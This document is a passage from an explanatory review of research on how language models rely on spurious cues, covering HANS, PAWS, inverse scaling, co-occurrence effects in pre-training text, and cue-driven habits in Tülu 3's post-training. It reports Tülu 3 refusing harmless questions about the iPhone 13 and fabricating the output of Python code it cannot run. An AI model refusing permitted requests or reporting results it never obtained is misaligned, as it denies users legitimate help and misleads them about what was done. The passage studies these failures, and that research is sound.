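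A low HEUR score does not always mean that a model has learned the task, though, because random guessing also scores 0. Much of the fall in BERT base's score came from its accuracy dropping from 97.3% to 62.0% on the items where the cue is right. Its average accuracy over the two halves rose only from 50% to 53%, so it had mostly stopped following the cue without learning what to use instead. RoBERTa large ended with an average of 96%, and Bandel and colleagues reasonably describe this part of HANS as practically solved for that model.

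Bandel and colleagues got weaker results on PAWS. The best model was ELECTRA large, another pre-trained model of the same period, with 56.6% overall and only 42.0% on the non-paraphrases. After six passes, RoBERTa large had a slightly worse HEUR score than RoBERTa base (70.9 against 68.2). Size helped more in a third task, deciding whether a passage answers a question. The test used 365 questions that crowd workers had rewritten to share more words with the passage. After one pass, ELECTRA's HEUR score was 37.1 for the base model and 18.1 for the large one, and the scores hardly changed after six.

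Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at learning from rare examples because of something they acquire in pre-training. As a partial test, they sorted 3,000 new sentences by the probability a group of language models gave them, then measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that occur. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa improved on the base versions by 4% and 8% on probable sentences, and by 15% and 33% on improbable ones. The result fits the idea that larger models learn more from rare material, but it does not connect that ability to the exceptions in MultiNLI.

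### Cues planted in a prompt

The strongest claims that larger size makes the reliance worse come from prompting. Tang and colleagues paired a neutral word with one label in the prompt's four examples and with the other label in the test texts. The table shows how many points of accuracy each size of Meta's OPT models lost when the word was "movie". The last column is for a different task, picking out a film director's name, in which the cue marked the director in the examples and an actor in the test text.

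| Model | SST2 (film reviews) | MR (film reviews) | CR (product reviews) | OLID (offensive posts) | Director's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 16.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 6.6 |

Tang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that larger models rely more on the cue in both kinds of task. The largest model lost the most on three of the four classification datasets, but the other film review dataset showed no trend, and on directors' names the losses shrank as the models grew. When the cue was a whole sentence ("This is a shortcut"), the largest model lost the least on product reviews.

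The contrast between their two GPT-2 models is even less informative. GPT2-large lost an average of 34 points on the three review datasets, compared with one point for GPT2-base. But GPT2-base scored only 50% to 52% before cues were added, which is near chance, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Where the trend does hold, it may reflect a normally useful ability. Larger models are better at picking up a pattern from a few examples, and the pattern in these prompts had no counterexamples. One example was enough to establish it. In prompts with eight examples, putting the cue in just one lowered accuracy more than putting it in four.

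### Tasks on which larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which models do worse as they get larger. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. The organisers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some the entrants had no access to. They also checked that people agreed with the answers, and agreement was at least 98% on every task.

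In several of the tasks, a familiar association points to the wrong answer. For one called NeQA, a program inserted "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, so that a model had to say whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models answered roughly at random. Larger ones often did worse than random, apparently because they had learned that beagles are dogs but failed to account for the "not". McKenzie and colleagues call answering the question without the "not" a distractor task, an easier task that a model may do instead of the one it was given.

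In another task, Memo Trap, models were asked to write a well-known saying with a different last word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the usual ending, "fonder". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, also scored below chance, and the original version of GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

In Hindsight Neglect, the cue came from the examples in the prompt. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to use a bet's expected value, the average result if someone made the same bet many times, to judge whether the bet was worth taking. In all the solved examples, people won the good bets and lost the bad ones, so a model can fit them by looking only at whether the person won, much as it could fit Tang and colleagues' examples by looking for "movie". In the test question, the person loses a good bet or wins a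 bad one.

These tasks show that larger models can do worse, but not how often this happens, because entrants chose tasks with that pattern. Some of the trends also reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, including NeQA, Memo Trap and Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell with size and then rose again. It kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

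Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. This would explain the U shape, but they did not test this explanation. They also warn that a rising curve doesn't mean a task is solved. The largest model often did no better than the smallest, and on NeQA even the best model was near chance.

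With a solved example in the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks got steadily worse with model size. Adding written reasoning to the example (chain-of-thought prompting) made accuracy rise with size on NeQA and three other tasks. Whether the same model follows a distractor can therefore depend on the prompt.

Larger models also do worse on some ordinary benchmark questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems by testing models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They make up 11.3% of the problems from BoolQ, a reading test, but only 3.9% from the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Selection matters here too, since some problems will favour smaller models by chance. The title also points to an explanation unrelated to cues, which is that larger models lose marks because their answers are too long.

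### HANS and PAWS without fine-tuning

Newer models can attempt HANS without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested chat models with no examples, with three random MultiNLI examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives percentage accuracy on non-entailed items, where the cue suggests the wrong answer. "Overlap" and "clause" stand for the lexical overlap and constituent parts of HANS.

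| Model | Overlap, no examples | Overlap, 3 examples | Overlap, reasoning | Clause, no examples | Clause, 3 examples | Clause, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.0 | 75.3 | 46.0 | 25.4 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2 | 48.5 | 74.6 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.7 | 3.6 | 69.7 | 34.9 | 1.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2 | – | 96.1 | 40.1 | – | 68.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.8 | – | 99.1 | 11.1 | – | 71.6 |
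| GPT-3.5 | 83.8 | 38.7 | 77.3 | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless they reason step by step. This is clearly true of Llama 2 when it is given three examples: the 70-billion-parameter version answered "entailment" to almost everything. With no examples, however, the three sizes of Llama 2 did about equally well on overlap, and the largest did best on clauses. The larger Llama 3 model did better than the smaller one on overlap but much worse on clauses, unless it reasoned step by step.

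GPT-4 got every overlap item right without examples, so it did not apply the rule that BERT had followed consistently. However, HANS had been public since 2019, and GPT-4 may have seen it, or items like it, in training. GPT-4 was less reliable with other cues. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to ordinary hypotheses, which do not change the right answer. GPT-4's accuracy without examples fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. This looks like the old association between negation and contradiction, although such odd additions could also cause errors for other reasons.

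Every model scored lower on PAWS than on ordinary Quora pairs, and stronger models did not consistently do better. GPT-4 fell from 73.7% to 64.2%, GPT-3.5 from 81.2% to 74.3%, Gemini-Pro from 75.9% to 47.4%, and Llama 2 70B from 71.7% to 52.0%. GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on both datasets.

### Why the results differ

One ability could explain the seemingly contradictory results of the fine-tuning and prompting studies. If larger models learn more from a few examples, they should benefit more from rare counterexamples in a training set of almost 400,000 pairs. They should also be quicker to pick up a planted cue from four examples that are all consistent with it. Whether size helps would then depend on the examples the model sees.

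A comparison by Yuan and colleagues supports this. Three MultiNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed overlap items from 83.8% to 38.7%, while three examples from the challenge sets raised it to 90.3%. The model was the same throughout, so the change in accuracy came from the examples. On clause items, accuracy fell from 40.2% with no examples to 9.3% with the MultiNLI examples, and recovered only to 35.0% with the challenge-set examples.

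More pre-training also seems to make some core features easy enough to learn from the available data, while others remain too difficult. Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base usually relied on a simple grammatical rule rather than the presence of "the", even without counterexamples. On HANS, where the core feature is more complex, pre-trained models needed counterexamples. On PAWS, the counterexamples in the Quora data weren't enough, because the same words can appear in many more arrangements.

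The fine-tuned models in these comparisons had at most a few hundred million parameters, while most of the prompted ones had billions. Some of the disagreement could come from this difference in size, because none of the studies both fine-tuned and prompted every size in a single series of models on the same cue. The harm from over-parameterisation that Sagawa and colleagues found is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because it arose in reweighted training, which is quite different from prompting.

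### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, might do better, but a brief search found no HANS or PAWS scores for them or for the frontier models of 2026. The closest test, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), varied the amount of reasoning instead of the model's size.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 were tested on nine of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. Accuracy was above 98% on a logic task on which many earlier large models had scored close to zero, and most of the models were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect. Memo Trap was a partial exception, since Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Overall, the traps that caught larger models in 2022 and 2023 no longer worked very well.

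Gema and colleagues then wrote new tasks that did cause errors. In one, the model reads that someone has two things, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it was prompted to reason more. In one case it multiplied an irrelevant 13 by 2 and answered 26.

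DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell further in a different comparison, in which Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements in the prompt, accuracy was about 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that reasoning causes the errors, because a model may also write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

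Another version, which uses the wording of a famous puzzle but asks something trivial, comes closer to a spurious lexical association. One question gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often named the Birthday Paradox and tried to apply its solution. The o3 model did better when Gema and colleagues added more irrelevant statements, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognise. The familiar wording acts as a cue that triggers a method of solution instead of a single label.

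In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Solved examples largely corrected this. But when the examples came from one group of students and the test from another, the models made large errors, and more reasoning did not reduce them. Like the three MultiNLI examples given to GPT-3.5, these examples helped only when they matched the test.

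Some recent evidence also comes from edited items, though only for small models. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording school science questions from ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark, lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by between 6 and 10 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from rewordings that made the questions unclear, and a few rewordings turned wrong answers into right ones. The drop suggests some dependence on the original wording, but both models still answered most of the reworded questions correctly.

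## Which associations come from the pre-training text itself?

A model can favour one answer over another even before any fine-tuning, because of which words often occur together in its pre-training text. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) illustrates this with invented counts, in which "Canada" occurs with "Toronto" 246 times, with "Ottawa" 19 times and with "London" 8 times. Suppose a model has learned that one of these cities comes next in a text about Canada, but has not yet learned how "the capital of" changes the answer. It minimises its loss by giving each city a probability equal to its share of the 273 occurrences, which is 90% for Toronto and 7% for Ottawa. It will then complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto".

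The arithmetic is the same as for "nobody" in the invented NLI dataset, but here the skew comes from what people normally write about rather than from a badly designed writing task. People write about Toronto more than Ottawa, so "Toronto" is a good guess for the next Canadian city in a text. It is a bad guess only when other words, such as "capital of", determine the answer. A model that reads enough sentences about the capital of Canada can learn to predict "Ottawa" in those cases, so most of the errors probably involve facts that the text seldom states.

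### Facts and frequent pairings

Kang and Choi tested this on four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models' pre-training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so anyone can count the words in it. They took 41 kinds of facts, such as where someone was born or who owns a company, and turned each fact into an unfinished sentence. They then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the right answer.

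Models of every size were less accurate when the right answer made up a smaller share of the words that occur with the subject. Larger models got more facts right overall but showed the same pattern, as did models fine-tuned on 70% of the facts. The largest model, GPT-J, completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google" instead of "Nokia". Google occurs with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia in 1,744. GPT-J also gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name occurs with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19.

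In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer occurred with the subject more often in the pre-training text than the right answer did. This share was 15% when the right answer ranked second among the words that occur most often with the subject, and 85% when it ranked about 64th. Kang and Choi take this as evidence that frequent pairings override the right answer, but part of the increase would appear even if the model picked wrong answers at random. When the right answer ranks 64th, 63 words occur with the subject more often, and a random wrong answer has a good chance of being one of them. The other 62% of errors need another explanation, because in those the wrong answer didn't occur with the subject more often than the right one.

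Some of the errors may also be reasonable guesses. Nineteen documents can mention both Tim Mitchell and Detroit without any of them saying he was born there. A model that has never read where he was born has no better evidence than the places that usually occur with his name.

Frequent pairings are also often right. Kang and Choi tried a rule that picks, from all the answers to questions of the same kind, the one that occurs most often with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when restricted to the same answers. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how the subject and the answer are related.

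Fine-tuning on the facts does not fully solve the problem. Kang and Choi found that fine-tuned models had trouble memorising facts in their fine-tuning data whose subject and object rarely appeared together in the Pile. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu report that models fine-tuned on a few texts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

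Kang and Choi found the same correlation in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not published the models' training text, so Kang and Choi had to use counts from the Pile instead. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) compares how well models answer questions about Arab names, places and foods with how often these occur in a large web collection. For Arabic names and foods, performance rose gradually with frequency. Raw counts are imperfect here too, because many of the Arabic words have other meanings unrelated to the person or dish.

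### Frequent numbers

In arithmetic, a model can't excuse a wrong answer by never having read the fact, because it can work the answer out. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They sorted the first numbers by how often they occur in the Pile and computed a performance gap:

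gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 points. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, which GPT-J was trained on.

When Razeghi and colleagues sorted the multiplications by how often the first number and the answer occur close together, the accuracy gap rose to 89.9 points. This fits the idea that the model partly recalls products it has read. More solved examples didn't close the gap. With 16, it was still 73.3 points when the problems were sorted by the first number alone. But with 16 examples, GPT-J converted decades to years correctly every time, however frequent the numbers were. That task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, so the model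 may have found a rule it could apply to any number.

Razeghi and colleagues say explicitly that they are not making a causal claim. An alternative explanation is that small and round numbers, which are probably among the most frequent in ordinary text, are also easier to multiply. But size can't explain everything, since GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23.

Razeghi and colleagues also argue that a model that has learned to reason should do about equally well on frequent and rare numbers. This seems too strict, because a model that has learned a method imperfectly could be calculating and still do better on numbers that appeared more often in its training data.

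### Separating cause from correlation

Studies of factual knowledge have the same problem. If people often write about Paris as the capital of France, a model has many chances to learn both the fact and the association between the words "Paris" and "France". A correlation between how often the words appear together and the model's answer can't show which of the two produced the answer.

The direct way to find out would be to change the counts in the text, pre-train the model again and see whether its answers change. That is very expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, instead estimate the effect from existing models. They first draw a diagram of what they assume influences what. The diagram shows which other influences, *z*, a comparison has to hold constant. They then use a standard formula:

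P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

Here "do(X)" means that someone sets X instead of observing it. The formula compares cases only within groups that have the same *z*, then averages the results, weighting each group by how common it is.

For pairings, X is whether a word is the subject's most frequent partner, Y is whether the model answers with that word, and *z* is the number of sentences containing both the word and the subject, sorted into five bands. For instance, the browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so both pairs are in the same band. Elazar and colleagues compare how often the model answers with the most frequent partner and with the second most frequent.

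They do this for normal sentences, such as "Safari is a product of", and for sentences that take the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to". A model that ignores the relation would complete both with "Apple".

When an answer was the most frequent partner in the pre-training text, its probability rose by 18.5 percentage points in the smaller of the two original BERT models and by 19.8 in the larger. The average increase over 25 other BERT models, trained with different random starting values, was 17.8 points, with little variation. Models with random parameters showed almost no effect, as expected. Across relations, the effect ranged from 57.6 points for capitals to almost nothing for occupations.

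Elazar and colleagues trained their own version of RoBERTa, which showed an effect of only 5.8 points. The model depended more on which answer most often goes with the sentence pattern, regardless of the subject, with an effect of 16.6 points. Different models can therefore pick up different associations from the same text.

This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but it depends on the diagram including every relevant influence, an assumption Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they can't test. The bands are also wide. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, and both pairs fall in the top band.

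The method can also count errors that don't come from spurious associations. BERT models may complete the altered sentence "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". This could be because the two names often appear together, or because the model has learned the fact but doesn't account for the "not". The large effect for capitals may include some of these negation errors.

These models are small by present standards, and there is evidence that larger ones depend less on simple counts. In Google Books, "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention what readers already know. Earlier work found that small models named typical colours no better than a program that used only such counts and got about 40% right. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reports that large models did far better. As the models grew, the correlation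 between their answers and the counts levelled off, so counts of neighbouring words can't explain the improvement. Kang and Choi's finding that the correlation for facts persists in larger models is compatible with this, because a model can learn that bananas are yellow from many kinds of sentence, while an obscure person's birthplace may appear in only one.

### Familiar conclusions

Information from pre-training can also affect tasks where the model is supposed to ignore it. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B label a hypothesis as entailed because it is familiar from pre-training. They did not fine-tune the models on natural language inference (NLI).

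Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, has 1,784 short test pairs, half of them entailments. Each sentence links the same two things, so the answer depends only on the words that link them. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". McKenna and colleagues then replaced the link in the premise with a random one of a suitable type, as in "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is as familiar as before but no longer follows, so a model that answers "entailment" is almost always wrong. (In a manual check, 9.6% of the new premises did entail the hypothesis by accident.)

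To find out which hypotheses were familiar, the researchers asked the model whether each one, shown alone, was true, false or unknown. They call a hypothesis "attested" if the model answered "true". With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM.

Familiarity made the wrong answer more likely, but the premise still affected GPT-3.5's answers. The model answered "entailment" to 77.6% of the attested hypotheses when they were paired with their original premises, nearly twice as many as with random premises.

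One of the four solved examples in the prompt rules out reading the question as a conditional in elementary logic. The prompt had the form "If [premise], then [hypothesis]", and in elementary logic such a sentence counts as true whenever its second half is true. But in the example, "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", even though Google did buy it. McKenna and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, and the error rates barely changed, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

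To measure the effect on scores, they divided the original items by whether relying on familiarity would give the right answer. The scores below range from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect performance). RTE-1 is an older NLI dataset with longer and more varied sentences.

| Model | Levy/Holt, familiarity helps | Levy/Holt, familiarity misleads | RTE-1, familiarity helps | RTE-1, familiarity misleads |
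|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing when relying on familiarity would give the wrong answer. But PaLM lost only 3.7 points on RTE-1, so the bias may do little harm on some datasets.

The division relies on each model's own answers about what is true, which may reflect quirks of the prompt as well as the training text. McKenna and colleagues therefore repeated the Levy/Holt test using a majority vote of the three models. GPT-3.5's drop shrank from 74 points to 47, while the other two models' drops grew slightly. The effect is real, but its size for GPT-3.5 depends a lot on how one measures familiarity.

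Names seem to help models recognise familiar statements. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names and nouns in Levy/Holt with others of the same type, so that "India exports tons of rice" might become "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". The entailments still hold, but GPT-3.5 recognised only 66.5% of them with rare substitutes and 55.3% with frequent ones, compared with 92.3% with the original words. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the more often something appears in a model's training text, the harder it is for the model to draw new inferences about it. A simpler explanation is that models reject statements they recognise as false, and are more likely to recognise a false statement about Helsinki than one about an obscure town.

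McKenna and colleagues also found a bias based on how often expressions occur, which doesn't depend on knowing the facts. Specific expressions are usually rarer than general ones, and entailment often runs from the specific to the general, as from "sprint" to "run". A model could therefore guess "entailment" whenever the expression in the premise is rarer than the one in the hypothesis. By their counts, this rule is right for 972 of the 1,192 Levy/Holt items where the frequencies clearly differ (82%), but for only 54% of such items in RTE-1.

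To test it, they used random premises again and replaced the names with labels like "location X" so the models could not recognise the statements. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise had the rarer expression. On the original Levy/Holt items, scores were about 10 points lower where the rule gives the wrong answer, a much smaller drop than the one for familiarity.

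LLaMA and PaLM had no post-training, so both biases probably come from pre-training. GPT-4 also showed both biases in a smaller test, where it beat the best random strategy by 14.8 points when familiarity helped and by 5.6 points when familiarity was misleading.

Changing a single name can change a model's answer. In one psychology problem, people read a description of a woman called Linda and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) reports tests on 500 problems of this kind with the name changed. The change affected whether GPT-3.5 was right on 182 of them, and 164 of these shifts went in the same direction. GPT-4o showed no such tendency when it answered directly (14 shifts one way and 18 the other). When it reasoned step by step, the split was 64 to 22, so reasoning did not remove the influence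 of the name.

### Probable answers to a cipher

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the training task, predicting the next word ("autoregression"), and work out which errors it should cause. They predict that models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is probable text, even if probability has no bearing on what is right.

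One test by McCoy and colleagues uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The method is the same for any shift, but they estimate that a shift of 13, which people often use to hide the answers to puzzles, is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much better at decoding messages with a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it", written with a shift of two, as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

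The wrong answer is not a random string of letters but mostly ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every answer but one, so the second makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some weight to wrong answers.

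Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right word fits with a weight of 0.9 and a wrong word with 0.1, but the wrong word is 20 times as common. Multiplying each weight by the word's relative frequency gives 0.9 for the right word and 2 for the wrong one, so the wrong word scores higher. If more practice with the cipher changes the weights to 0.99 and 0.01, the products are 0.99 and 0.2, and the right word scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training on next-word prediction should produce behaviour like this, not that models carry out the calculation.

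The test of how an answer's probability affects accuracy used sentences from a news site as probable answers. Improbable answers were made by replacing some words with unlikely words of the same length and shuffling the order, which produced sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. Trouble with spelling can't explain the difference, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words correctly.

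Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. For *x* = 328, it also correctly calculated 9/5 *x* + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to calculate 7/5 *x* + 31.

These experiments show that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. McCoy and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They mostly used plain prompts that did not ask for reasoning, and they left the effects of post-training for later work.

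Reasoning training seems to help. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. This would be expected if a model that decodes more carefully guesses less but still falls back on probable text when it is unsure. The sensitivity could also remain because o1's training probably included next-word prediction, as the study notes.

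### Clauses that look like instructions to calculate

Another kind of association, seen in school mathematics problems, links a phrase to an arithmetical operation. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) includes a test that adds a clause containing a number irrelevant to the answer. An invented example is "A shop sells 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, but 5 of them are slightly bruised. How many apples does it sell?" The answer is 70, but a model that subtracts the bruised apples gets 65. Models made such errors, which suggests that they had learned to associate this kind of wording with an operation regardless of whether the question required it.

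The errors have other possible explanations. Textbook problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also assume that the bruised apples matter. The extra clause makes the problem longer and adds another number, and either change could cause errors regardless of what the clause means.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a way to separate these explanations. For each irrelevant clause, the study adds a filler clause to another copy of the problem. The filler contains the same number and is about as long, but does not suggest a calculation. In the invented example, the filler might be that the shop is at 5 Mill Lane. If a model does worse with the bruised apples than with the address, the cause must be how it interprets the clause, not the number or the length.

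The same study also suggests that length alone does little harm. Adding filler clauses lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when the model answered directly and by 1.6 points when it reasoned step by step. However, irrelevant statements that suggest a calculation can still mislead newer models, as they did Claude Opus 4 in the fruit-counting task.

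## What cues do chat models pick up from post-training data?

A chat model's post-training data combines several datasets, each with its own style of prompt. If a style occurs in only one dataset, it predicts whatever that dataset teaches, much as the word "nobody" predicts the label "contradiction" in SNLI. The model can then learn to respond to the style instead of the request.

The clearest evidence comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose post-training data is public. The research institute Ai2 first trained it to imitate about 940,000 written replies. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to maths problems with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, 93% of the replies to problems with parts marked "1." and "2." contain that phrase. When they removed the phrase from the data and retrained the model, the model never used it, so the habit did not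 come from pre-training. The model also used the phrase less often when they included more two-part problems whose replies lacked it.

Such habits might reveal what a model was trained on. *idSCD* (2026) proposes using a dataset's associations between keywords and labels as a fingerprint to look for in a trained model.

### From a strange reply to its source

Most habits are harder to trace than a stock phrase. Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF, which starts from a bad reply and looks for the training examples that could have taught it:

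1. A language model describes every training prompt and every training reply in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". TURF groups similar descriptions of prompts together.
2. A language model describes the bad reply in the same way and picks out the descriptions that best capture what is wrong with it.
3. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training replies and counts the features of the prompts that go with them.
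4. The suspected cue is whichever feature of the user's prompt has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes answers a formally worded question about language with code. TURF found highly formal vocabulary in 831 of 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, with about 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

The figure for "elucidate" is better evidence than TURF's count. The count shows how often prompts that led to code were formal, but a feature common in every kind of prompt would also get a high count. The figure for "elucidate" measures how often prompts containing the word come from a coding dataset, a pattern a model could exploit. Murray and colleagues do not report retraining Tülu 3 without those prompts, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

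Some cues come from very few examples. Tülu 3 learns who made it from only 220 prompts, but it sometimes claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models. The data contains several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refuses many kinds of harmless questions about that phone. It seems to have learned to refuse when the phone's name appears, rather than when someone asks for confidential information.

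### Inventions the model denies

Murray and colleagues tested one of these explanations more thoroughly by changing the training data. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users, for instance by rejecting a false premise. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and every reply denies that the person invented it.

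Tülu 3 also learned to deny correct claims about who invented something. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. The 250 examples make up less than one in 3,700 of the full set, but they all give the same answer to the same form of question. A model can fit them either by checking who invented what or by denying every invention asked about in this form.

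They retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, and with different numbers of added examples in which the invention was real and the model answered normally. The model denied real inventions less often when they removed examples with false inventions or added examples with real ones. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also made these denials less frequent, so prompts on other subjects had contributed to them.

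In all these versions, the model still rejected over 90% of the false inventions, so it could do what the 250 examples were meant to teach without denying so many true inventions. The retraining is much stronger evidence of a cause than a count of words in the data, although it left out the later stages of reinforcement learning.

### A change of style lowers accuracy

A cue can also affect how a model works out an answer. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks involve extracting information from a text. They have a recognisable layout, with phrases like "You will be shown" and "Context:", and often require a one-word answer. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, into this layout without asking for short answers.

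Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, and were often a single word with no working. Its accuracy fell by 14%. Replies from Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, hardly changed in length or accuracy, which suggests that the new layout did not make the questions harder in themselves. Llama 3.1 with different post-training would have been a better comparison, because Qwen2 also differs from Tülu 3 in its pre-training.

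Mathematical notation had a similar effect. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets uses LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. In that dataset, 65% of replies call a Python program for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these replies, it makes up the program's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths problems made it do this 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

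### Larger sizes and later training

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the same replies. Murray and colleagues compared the versions on three habits: giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, leaving out the usual introduction when a prompt contained "Write a Python function", and using a particular format for maths solutions when the problem came with a character's backstory. They measured each habit by adding its cue to a set of prompts and recording how much the model's behaviour changed.

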